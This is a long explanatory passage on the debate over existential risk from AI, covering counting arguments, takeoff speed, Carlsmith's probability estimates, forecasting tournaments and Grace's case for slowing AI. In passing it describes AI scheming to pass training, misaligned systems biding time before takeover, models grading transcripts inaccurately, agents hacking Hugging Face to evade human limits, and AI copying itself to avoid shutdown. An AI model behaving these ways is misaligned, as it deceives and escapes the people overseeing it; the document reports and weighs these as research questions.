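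A critic of the optimists gives a more concrete version, in which human overseers press a thumbs-up button whenever an AI system's answer makes them happy. If the button and the happiness always go together during training, a system that cares about the button will score as well as one that cares about people. The two would behave differently only once they could press the button themselves. A system might also engage in what researchers call scheming, which means behaving well because it knows that it is in training and that good behaviour will get it released. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore lists as one precondition for the danger that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

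Many pessimists add what *Counting arguments in AI safety* calls a counting argument. A superintelligent system could have any of a vast range of goals, and only a small fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Without a good reason to think that training selects for those goals, the system will probably end up with one of the others.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on new examples, which is known to be false. There are vastly more ways for a network to memorise its training examples and get everything else wrong than to learn the rule behind them. They cite an experiment by Caballero and colleagues in which a network trained on 992 of the 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers learned to add pairs it had never seen. Almost every conceivable function that gets those 992 right does badly on the rest. Ordinary training avoids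 networks that only memorise, even though they are not hard to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones.

Belrose and Pope argue that the error is to treat all possibilities as equally likely. A die could come to rest on a corner in many orientations, but it almost never does. They also doubt that an AI system has a hidden goal separate from its behaviour. They see "goal" as a convenient summary of what a system tends to do, as when we say that a frog hunts flies. In their view, it makes no sense to ask whether the frog is really after flies or small black dots, since it catches its food either way. On this account, training only has to produce good behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet.

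One commenter answered that networks avoid memorising partly because engineers spent years working out how to prevent it. Researchers have no equally well-tested remedy for scheming, so success with an old, solved problem is weak evidence about a new one. The frog example is also less reassuring than it seems, because the difference between flies and black dots matters once the frog lives among black pebbles, and a superintelligent system would meet many situations that its training didn't include.

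A small experiment suggests that each side is partly right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran to the right-hand end anyway. It had learned the wrong goal, as pessimists would expect. But that goal was close to the intended one, and nothing like a random draw from all conceivable goals. The counting argument therefore proves too much, as Belrose and Pope say. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, goes further, writing on his website, TurnTrout, that the field rests partly on confused ideas. But the objections to the counting argument don't refute the argument from evolution, which requires only that the learned goal differ slightly from the intended one.

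People also disagree about how much it would matter if an AI's values were close to human values but not quite right. Grace noted in 2022 that image generators learn to draw convincing human faces from examples, without anyone listing the parts of a face, and they don't leave out the nose. Perhaps a system could learn human values from examples closely enough to produce a decent future. Pessimists reply that a system can know what people value and still not care. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, thought that systems nobody had managed to correct would probably be only subtly misaligned and that their values might even be better than ours. He put the chance that a takeover by such systems would be a catastrophe at 50%, while Carlsmith put it at 95%.

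Pope and Belrose's second reason for confidence is that developers have far more control over an AI system than parents or governments have over a person. Developers can copy the system, run thousands of controlled experiments on it and directly adjust every number inside it. Pope and Belrose also argue that training would tend to dismantle a secret plot, because the parts of the network used for plotting could be used for the task instead. Byrnes objected that brains learn too, yet a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. A commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope and Belrose* wondered whether the two sides had the same machines in mind. The commenter was very optimistic about systems not much smarter than the smartest humans, but worried about far smarter ones. Belrose says the case for control doesn't depend on future AI resembling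 today's language models, as long as developers can still look inside it and adjust it.

Critics of the book think this step needed stronger evidence than an analogy. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the first two parts the best explanation of the basic case for a general audience, but its author wasn't persuaded of the thesis because the book fails to address important counterarguments.

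### Is there one chance to get it right?

Engineers usually make new technology safe by watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky and Soares say this method stops working with superintelligence, because if a system took over the world, nobody could fix the mistake. Adler's review of their book, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with space probes. Engineers can only approximate the Martian atmosphere on Earth, so the first full test of a lander is the landing itself. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander that way, at a cost of more than a hundred million dollars.

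Whether there is one chance depends partly on how suddenly powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this question of speed in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that one project might build a system good enough at AI research to improve itself, with each improvement making the next one easier. Such a system might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, and then be stronger than everyone else together. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species able to reach the Moon.

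Hanson thought Yudkowsky was giving too much credit to a few great insights. He thought most progress comes from many small improvements and accumulated knowledge, most of which teams get from one another. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but neither allowed one small group to suddenly outgrow everyone else. Hanson therefore expected many AI systems with many owners, trading and competing, and no single moment when one of them could seize control.

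Both men could cite later developments as evidence. Several large companies have led the field, with rivals usually close behind, which looks more like Hanson's forecast. But their systems learn a wide range of skills through one general training method, with far less hand-built knowledge than Hanson had thought necessary. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero in support of his view. The program started with only the rules of Go and within three days surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that one board game was weak evidence about general ability. AI has not risen to superintelligence within weeks, but this counts only a little against Yudkowsky, because he expected the rapid rise to begin once AI could do AI research well.

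Pope has challenged the comparison with human evolution. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that in September 2023 he won a $50,000 first prize from Open Philanthropy for an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI abruptly becomes much more capable and leaves human values behind. He argued that human abilities grew rapidly once people began to pass on what they had learned, whereas earlier animals lost most of it when they died. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so he saw no similar source of sudden progress for AI. The prize is also slight evidence that the community's largest funder was willing to reward people who disagreed with its fears.

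Even gradual AI progress may give people only one chance. In *More Was Possible*, Collier criticised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as less coherent than its authors' earlier writing. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she explained that she doesn't think gradual progress guarantees safety. She thinks there is a strong argument that it might, and that the book fails to answer that argument. Her opponent replied that the "it" in the title means a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over. However gradual the progress, some system will be the first with that capability.

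Both of them can be right. A long series of slightly weaker systems would give developers a lot of practice, but the first one able to take over would still be a test they couldn't repeat. The outcome would depend on how closely that system resembled the one before. Most of what people had learned would carry over if it was a little better at the same things, but much less would if the earlier systems had behaved only because they had no chance of taking over.

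William MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found effective altruism, takes a position between Hanson's and Yudkowsky's in the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His best guess is that when AI fully automates AI research, the field will make as much progress in one year as it now makes in three to five. Others expect ten years' worth or more. He puts a 10 to 20% probability on much larger jumps, and says his lower expectation might explain much of his greater optimism compared with some of his colleagues. Even three years of progress in one would leave companies and governments much less time to learn from each system before the next arrived.

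### Would people notice and respond?

In his review of Carlsmith's report, Soares expects people to respond so badly that they would fail at alignment even if it weren't very hard. He also thinks they may get few useful warnings, because only a narrow range of AI systems would be strong enough to do enormous damage but too weak to survive the response. Carlsmith is more hopeful but shares some of this pessimism. He expects the least responsible developers to release risky systems first, which would put pressure on others to do the same or fall behind. A misaligned system might also behave well for a long time after its release, until it had a good chance of winning.

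The reasons for hope are more familiar than the reasons for fear. A company's managers, insurers and government would all want to stop its product from doing a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller accidents first, which is one of his main reasons for giving a 35% chance that damage on that scale never happens. One anonymous reviewer thought his gloomy comparison with climate change was misleading, because far fewer people will be able to build such systems than can burn coal. Aschenbrenner and Levinstein both stressed that a misaligned system would have to contend with other AI systems, many of them on the humans' side.

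Grace adds that humans came to dominate the Earth by cooperating and building on what others had learned, rather than through individual cleverness. AI systems would be up against all of that, including people with powerful software of their own. She also considers the objection that nothing has ever rapidly destroyed the world, so it seems unlikely that an AI could. One reader's good reply was that a small group of people could probably already start several deadly pandemics at once. This hasn't happened, most likely because almost nobody competent has tried, so the world's survival is weak evidence of what would happen if something did try.

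Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case for human control in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use them. The last stage is slow, as it was with electricity, which took decades to benefit factories fully because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same delay with AI, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, because regulation and caution slow adoption there. That would give people time to notice problems. They also think people can use audits, monitoring and restricted access to limit what a system can do, even if they never align it perfectly.

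Researchers at the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo runs, disagreed with almost all of this in a published reply. They deny that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are firm speed limits on progress, and that control is enough without alignment. The argument about slow adoption is strong against forecasts of overnight change throughout the economy, but weaker against a catastrophe that starts inside an AI company. The company can use a new system for its own research the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it.

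### Evidence from recent models

By 2026 both sides could point to the behaviour of real systems, and both could easily fit it to their views. In everyday use, AI models mostly do what people ask and refuse many harmful requests. Optimists take this as evidence that training gives systems roughly the intended aims. Pessimists say they would expect today's models to behave well even if they were misaligned, since a misaligned system that understood its position would do so.

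Bad behaviour is just as open to interpretation. Changing Lanes describes an Anthropic report in which models graded transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would get the writer punished, and 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. The reviewer, who had rejected the book for assuming that AI would come to want things, concedes that this might be starting to happen. A pessimist would notice that the models put their own aim ahead of the task. An optimist could reply that the aim was to spare someone from harm, which is much closer to human values than the alien preferences in the book.

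People are similarly divided over the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026. Pessimists think the hack showed that capable systems will coordinate to get around human limits. Optimists can call it the kind of early warning they had predicted, since it came while people could still respond.

The complaint that the pessimists' case is unfalsifiable has some force if both good and bad behaviour fit their theory, but it goes too far, because some findings would count against them. If researchers learned to read a system's aims from its internal workings, and kept finding the intended ones as models became more capable, a hidden mismatch would look much less likely. Observing a system's behaviour is a weaker test when the system may know that someone is watching.

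### How modest disagreements multiply

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting nearer-term events. The columns below follow Carlsmith's six steps.

| Reviewer | Possible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1tn damage | Power lost | Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
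|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians, May 2023) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
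| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, a more than hundredfold difference, yet their estimates for any one step differ by at most a factor of five. They differ most on whether alignment will be hard (75% against 15%), then on whether the damage would grow into a complete loss of human power (95% against 30%). Two people can therefore find each other's estimate for every step fairly reasonable and still reach totals that look absurd to each other.

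Similar totals can also hide large disagreements. Wallace's estimate is 2% and Carlsmith's is 5%, mostly because Wallace thinks such systems probably won't be possible by 2070. Once they are possible, his figures imply about a 17% chance that humanity loses power, twice Carlsmith's 8%. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the rest. They gave only a 40% chance that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Whether it would be depends largely on what makes a future good, and a record of accurate forecasts is little help in judging that.

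Soares thinks that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps pushes the estimate down. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low. Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who gives each of six steps a 90% chance gets 0.9⁶, or 53%. To reach 95%, they would need to be more than 99% sure of every step, and most people hesitate to write down numbers like that even when they should. They may also forget how much each step affects the probability of the next. If misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, then alignment has turned out to be hard and the authorities have failed to act on earlier warnings, so a further failure becomes more likely. A catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps.

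Some of the reviewers' answers fit this objection. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 65%, although his steps multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their direct answer, though medians of separate questions needn't multiply to the median of the whole. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit his steps. He also tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is weak reassurance, because he already had the longer version in mind. His better defence is that a direct guess has its own bias, because a single question such as "Will AI destroy us?" can lead people to overlook how many things must go wrong.

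Soares and Lifland prefer to ask what must go right. Suppose survival requires six things, such as developers solving alignment in time, every leading company using the solution, and nobody stealing a dangerous model. If each has a 60% chance, multiplying the chances gives about a 5% chance of survival and a 95% chance of doom, even though each safeguard will probably succeed. The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's and has the same weakness, since a society that can manage one of these things is more likely to manage the others. Which version someone chooses depends on whether they expect survival or disaster by default.

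People's estimates depend partly on where they started before looking at any of the steps in the argument. A commenter on *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* starts at about 50%, because no species has ever created something smarter than itself and so there is no record to consult. Someone who thinks of all the failed predictions of the end of the world will start close to zero. Carlsmith has some sympathy with the second approach. He writes that his scenario seems "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with are his friends and colleagues, who are in his circles because they are worried about it.

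MacAskill's argument with his critics came down to the same choice. He puts the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10%, depending on the definition, and calls a range of 1 to 40% for an AI takeover high but not extremely high. He asked how the book's defenders could be so confident that today's safety work would be insufficient, even with help from later AI systems and some extra time. One of them asked in return how he could be so confident that it would be enough.

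## Can the worried and the unworried persuade each other?

MacAskill and his critics argued in public comments, where neither side had much reason to concede. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies how to improve predictions, has twice given people who disagree about AI risk more time and better reasons to understand each other, but neither attempt brought their views much closer together.

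### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some of the experts were AI researchers, and others studied pandemics or extinction risks in general. Over four stages, the participants made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

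Forecasters can't be rewarded after an extinction they correctly predicted, so for questions about the years after 2030, FRI rewarded people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Reciprocal scoring assumes that people who judge others' opinions well also judge the future well. The best scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of extinction risk, which is reassuring if that assumption holds. But the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and many had been discussing forecasts together for years.

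The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. FRI counted a fall to below 5,000 people as extinction. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI's report on its second project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write that neither group persuaded the other much.

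Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. Only about two dozen experts answered, and the new question defined extinction more loosely.

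The two groups were closer on how to use extra resources. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide another $10,000 or 100 more researchers among threats to humanity. A superforecaster could think extinction from AI very unlikely and still think too few people were working on the risk.

Several participants blamed the lack of persuasion on the debate itself. One recalled that only about a third of the team joined in, and that a teammate said humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. Some colleagues suspected another round of AI hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely at why he disagreed. These are anecdotes, but they made it reasonable to ask whether a smaller group with more time would do better.

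### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with 22 people. It chose eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. FRI found them mostly through recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and from other effective altruists.

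FRI called this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The sceptics read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and others. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's positions. They also debated on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

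Their main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. A world in which billions of people lived comfortably under permanent AI rule would not count.

| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
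| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

Even the small shift among the concerned had little to do with the sceptics. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates, and three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so they did not move clearly in either direction.

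The narrow definition of catastrophe doesn't explain the gap either. Sceptics thought mass death more likely than extinction, partly because people in remote places would be hard to kill. But when FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned.

When opponents work together, their beliefs often shift only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations described some change in their beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

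### What would change their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually by 2030, might change people's estimates. A good crux needs an answer that would matter and a reasonable chance of getting that answer. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned person who starts at 25%. That person sees a 20% chance of good news that would lower the estimate to 6.2%. Without the news, it would rise to 29.7%. The average has to match the starting figure:

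0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics more, and its absence would reassure the concerned. FRI calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

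That 5% is the share of the disagreement that the answer to a single short-term question could settle. Several answers together might settle more, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) didn't measure how the questions were related, so nobody can simply add up their effects. FRI's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also points out that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to find one question that would bring them together, because if they had one, they would probably disagree less already.

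The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned would have learned most from progress or failure in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or AI systems that sought power in harmful ways. Learning more about many familiar topics, including AI's near-term effect on the economy, would have changed few minds. Theoretical arguments had little effect on the sceptics, who said a real demonstration of the dangers those arguments describe would affect them.

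*The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that this project does more than other forecasting work to explain its numbers, but argues that the cruxes still don't help a reader understand how the world works. The criticism is fair, because a reader who knows that a METR finding would change a sceptic's forecast still learns little about whether it should.

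### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and included more kinds of disaster. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic a 30% chance, of at least one of three outcomes: AI causes extinction, misaligned AI causes the loss of half the population, or AI causes average well-being to fall below 4 out of 10.

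Both groups also saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically valuable mental work by 2100. But the concerned expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that many tasks would still require people.

The sceptics, then, were not complacent about AI in general. Spread evenly over ten centuries, their 30% would be a chance of about 3.5% in each. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the thousand-year question covers outcomes that the 2100 question leaves out, so the two totals may match for different reasons. No forecaster has a track record on questions like this, and several participants stressed that they had little confidence in such distant predictions.

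### Does knowing more about AI safety make people worry?

After weeks of work, the sceptics in the second project could summarise the case for worrying well, and they still rejected it. This is evidence, at least for that group, against the suspicion among some readers of the tournament's results that the superforecasters hadn't properly understood the case. But Field (2025) argues in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that ignorance may explain the views of AI researchers more widely.

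Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

Field found two clusters of opinion. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that AGI should come soon. Others saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and they were more likely to say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters are loose, since 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about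 catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, which means at least a fifth agreed with both.

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the pessimists' argument about why AI would seek power, and 63% had either never heard of it or had heard only the term. 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly gives that 21% as the share who had heard of it.

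People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was clearer for "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Of those who knew that term, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

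Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read that research, and safety researchers learn its terms as part of their job. Including these people in the sample would produce some correlation between knowing the terms and worrying, even if learning them had never changed anyone's mind. Similarly, people who can define "transubstantiation" are probably more likely than average to be Catholic, but that isn't evidence that the doctrine is true. A sceptic could also argue that worry comes from unfamiliarity with ordinary machine learning, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about it.

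Field also tested directly whether reading changes minds, by randomly giving participants one of four short texts. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Months of study might also change minds more than a five-minute excerpt does.

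### Why the gap persists

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to what each group treats as normal. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the fact that many large mammals died out when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. This explanation fits the thousand-year results, because the sceptics accepted that AI might eventually displace humanity but expected it to take centuries.

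Both groups' starting points are open to argument. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared, one of the few changes of mind in the project that clearly came from evidence about the past. But such evidence can't settle the disagreement by itself, because people still have to decide whether AI is more like a new species or a new technology.

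The groups also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. In the comments under FRI's summary, one reader asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on every subject or only about AI, which would look like special pleading. FRI doesn't know, but could find out by asking the same people about other subjects. Another reader thought the difference came from the debate itself, because people who predict a break with history have to explain how it will happen, while those who expect no break can point to the past.

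A third reader answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so an argument that fails to persuade skilled forecasters probably isn't good enough. This is a serious point against very high estimates, but its strength depends on how far the forecasters' skill extends, and most evidence of that skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

It is unclear whose argument has more steps. When the concerned summarised their own position, their first point, like Soares's, was that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics left this point out when they summarised that position, which suggests they understood the other side a little less well than FRI concluded.

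Self-selection probably accounts for some of the gap. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meet-up, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who entered the field because they were already worried would also lose more by changing their minds than a superforecaster would by moving from 0.1% to 2%. But FRI also picked the sceptics for the low answers they had already given in the tournament. Because FRI chose both groups for their disagreement, the project can't measure how hard it would be to persuade someone undecided.

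People on both sides said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest important new evidence, although a wish to fit in could have the same effect. How someone came to a belief is a poor guide to whether it is true.

### The track record so far

The accuracy of short-term forecasts might show whose judgement to trust, but so far it hasn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030,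 but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

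Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel how much the speed of AI progress would affect the danger. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The table, from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years.

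| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

On these figures, an expert who went from being sure of slow progress to being sure of rapid progress would raise their estimate for 2100 fivefold, but it would still be far below Yudkowsky's or Soares's. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Most thought such smaller disasters were likely. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%.

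Underestimating AI's abilities therefore counts against the sceptics, but it doesn't settle the argument about catastrophe. The sceptics in the 2023 project already expected powerful AI this century. They doubted that it would develop dangerous goals, that it could kill everyone, and that society would fail to respond. Faster progress counts most against their expectation that AI would take centuries to displace humans. It would also leave society less time to respond, but it is much weaker evidence about what goals an AI system would have.

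An early comparison of track records also favours people who expect rapid change, because a forecast that AI won't reach some milestone until 2035 can be proven wrong in 2025, while a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 can't be proven wrong until the century ends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks. Most of the 2023 project's questions will have answers in 2030.

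## Does a high estimate of catastrophe imply slowing down?

Companies and governments have to decide how fast to develop AI long before anyone can check forecasts of catastrophe, and agreeing on a probability wouldn't settle the decision. Katja Grace thinks even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptably high. Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going really badly at 25%, and runs a company that builds some of the most capable systems in the world. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave far lower estimates, but still ranked AI first for new spending on threats to humanity.

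A slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the risk enough to outweigh what people lose by waiting. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks ten more years of research would barely change it has less reason to wait than someone who puts it at 10% and thinks two years would halve it. People also disagree about whether a slowdown would work and whether to count people who haven't been born yet.

### Grace's case for considering it

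For years, hardly anyone in Grace's part of the AI risk community argued for slowing AI down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, caricatures this history as a conversation. Some people decide that AI might kill everyone, so they try to design a perfectly good superintelligence first. After a decade and a half they give up. Someone suggests trying to stop others from building dangerous AI, and they answer that coordinating so many people would be unrealistic. Grace objects that the same people had taken on enormous technical obstacles with enthusiasm but treated political obstacles as a reason not to start.

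Slowing down, in Grace's sense, could mean less money for AI in general, a shift of effort from risky systems to safer ones, or a halt to particular kinds of work until researchers are confident that it is safe. She collected the reasons people gave her for rejecting all of these. The blogger Scott Alexander had listed several: that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and its most careful companies, so someone more reckless would build advanced AI first; that agreement among the world's governments looked hopeless; and that campaigning against AI companies would betray friends who worked there, whose goodwill might matter later. Grace also suspected some less noble motives. For instance, people who expect AI to cure ageing may not want to belong to the last generation that dies.

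She replies that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to slow it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

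These cases are good evidence that economic pressure doesn't make every useful technology inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about AI. A country that modified its children's genes would wait decades for any advantage over its rivals, whereas a company can sell a better AI model within weeks. The vaccine example also supports Grace's opponents, since it suggests that a ban can last for decades and cause many deaths.

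Grace also thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a treaty every party is constantly tempted to break. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, she points out, and needs no treaty because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who built it, accurate information might be enough to stop them. This works only if the information persuades people, and the Forecasting Research Institute's weeks of structured argument persuaded hardly anyone. Grace is more hopeful about people outside these circles, having found it easy to discuss the danger with Uber drivers and a make-up artist. She suspects that the firmest sceptics are intellectuals close to the AI risk community.

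In her view, even a delay of a year or two could be valuable, because it would give researchers more time and politics a chance to change, as public opinion did very quickly in February 2020. She tentatively guesses that some efforts to slow AI are a good idea, but says she could go either way. She is more confident that people had rejected the option without thinking it through.

### When is it a race?

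Grace uses games to test the fear of losing a race. Two players each choose whether to build. In an ordinary arms race, a player spends one unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. In what she calls the suicide race, both players lose everything if anyone builds. In the safety-or-suicide race, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the arms race rules apply. The table gives player 1's average result in each game.

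| | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only player 1 builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only player 2 builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 always does better by building in the arms race and by holding back in the suicide race. In the safety-or-suicide race, player 1 does better by copying player 2. If player 2 builds, player 1 loses 6 by building and 10 by holding back, but if player 2 holds back, player 1 loses 1 by building and nothing by holding back.

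The rules also determine where one kind of game turns into another. If *p* is the probability of destruction, then building alone brings

10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1,

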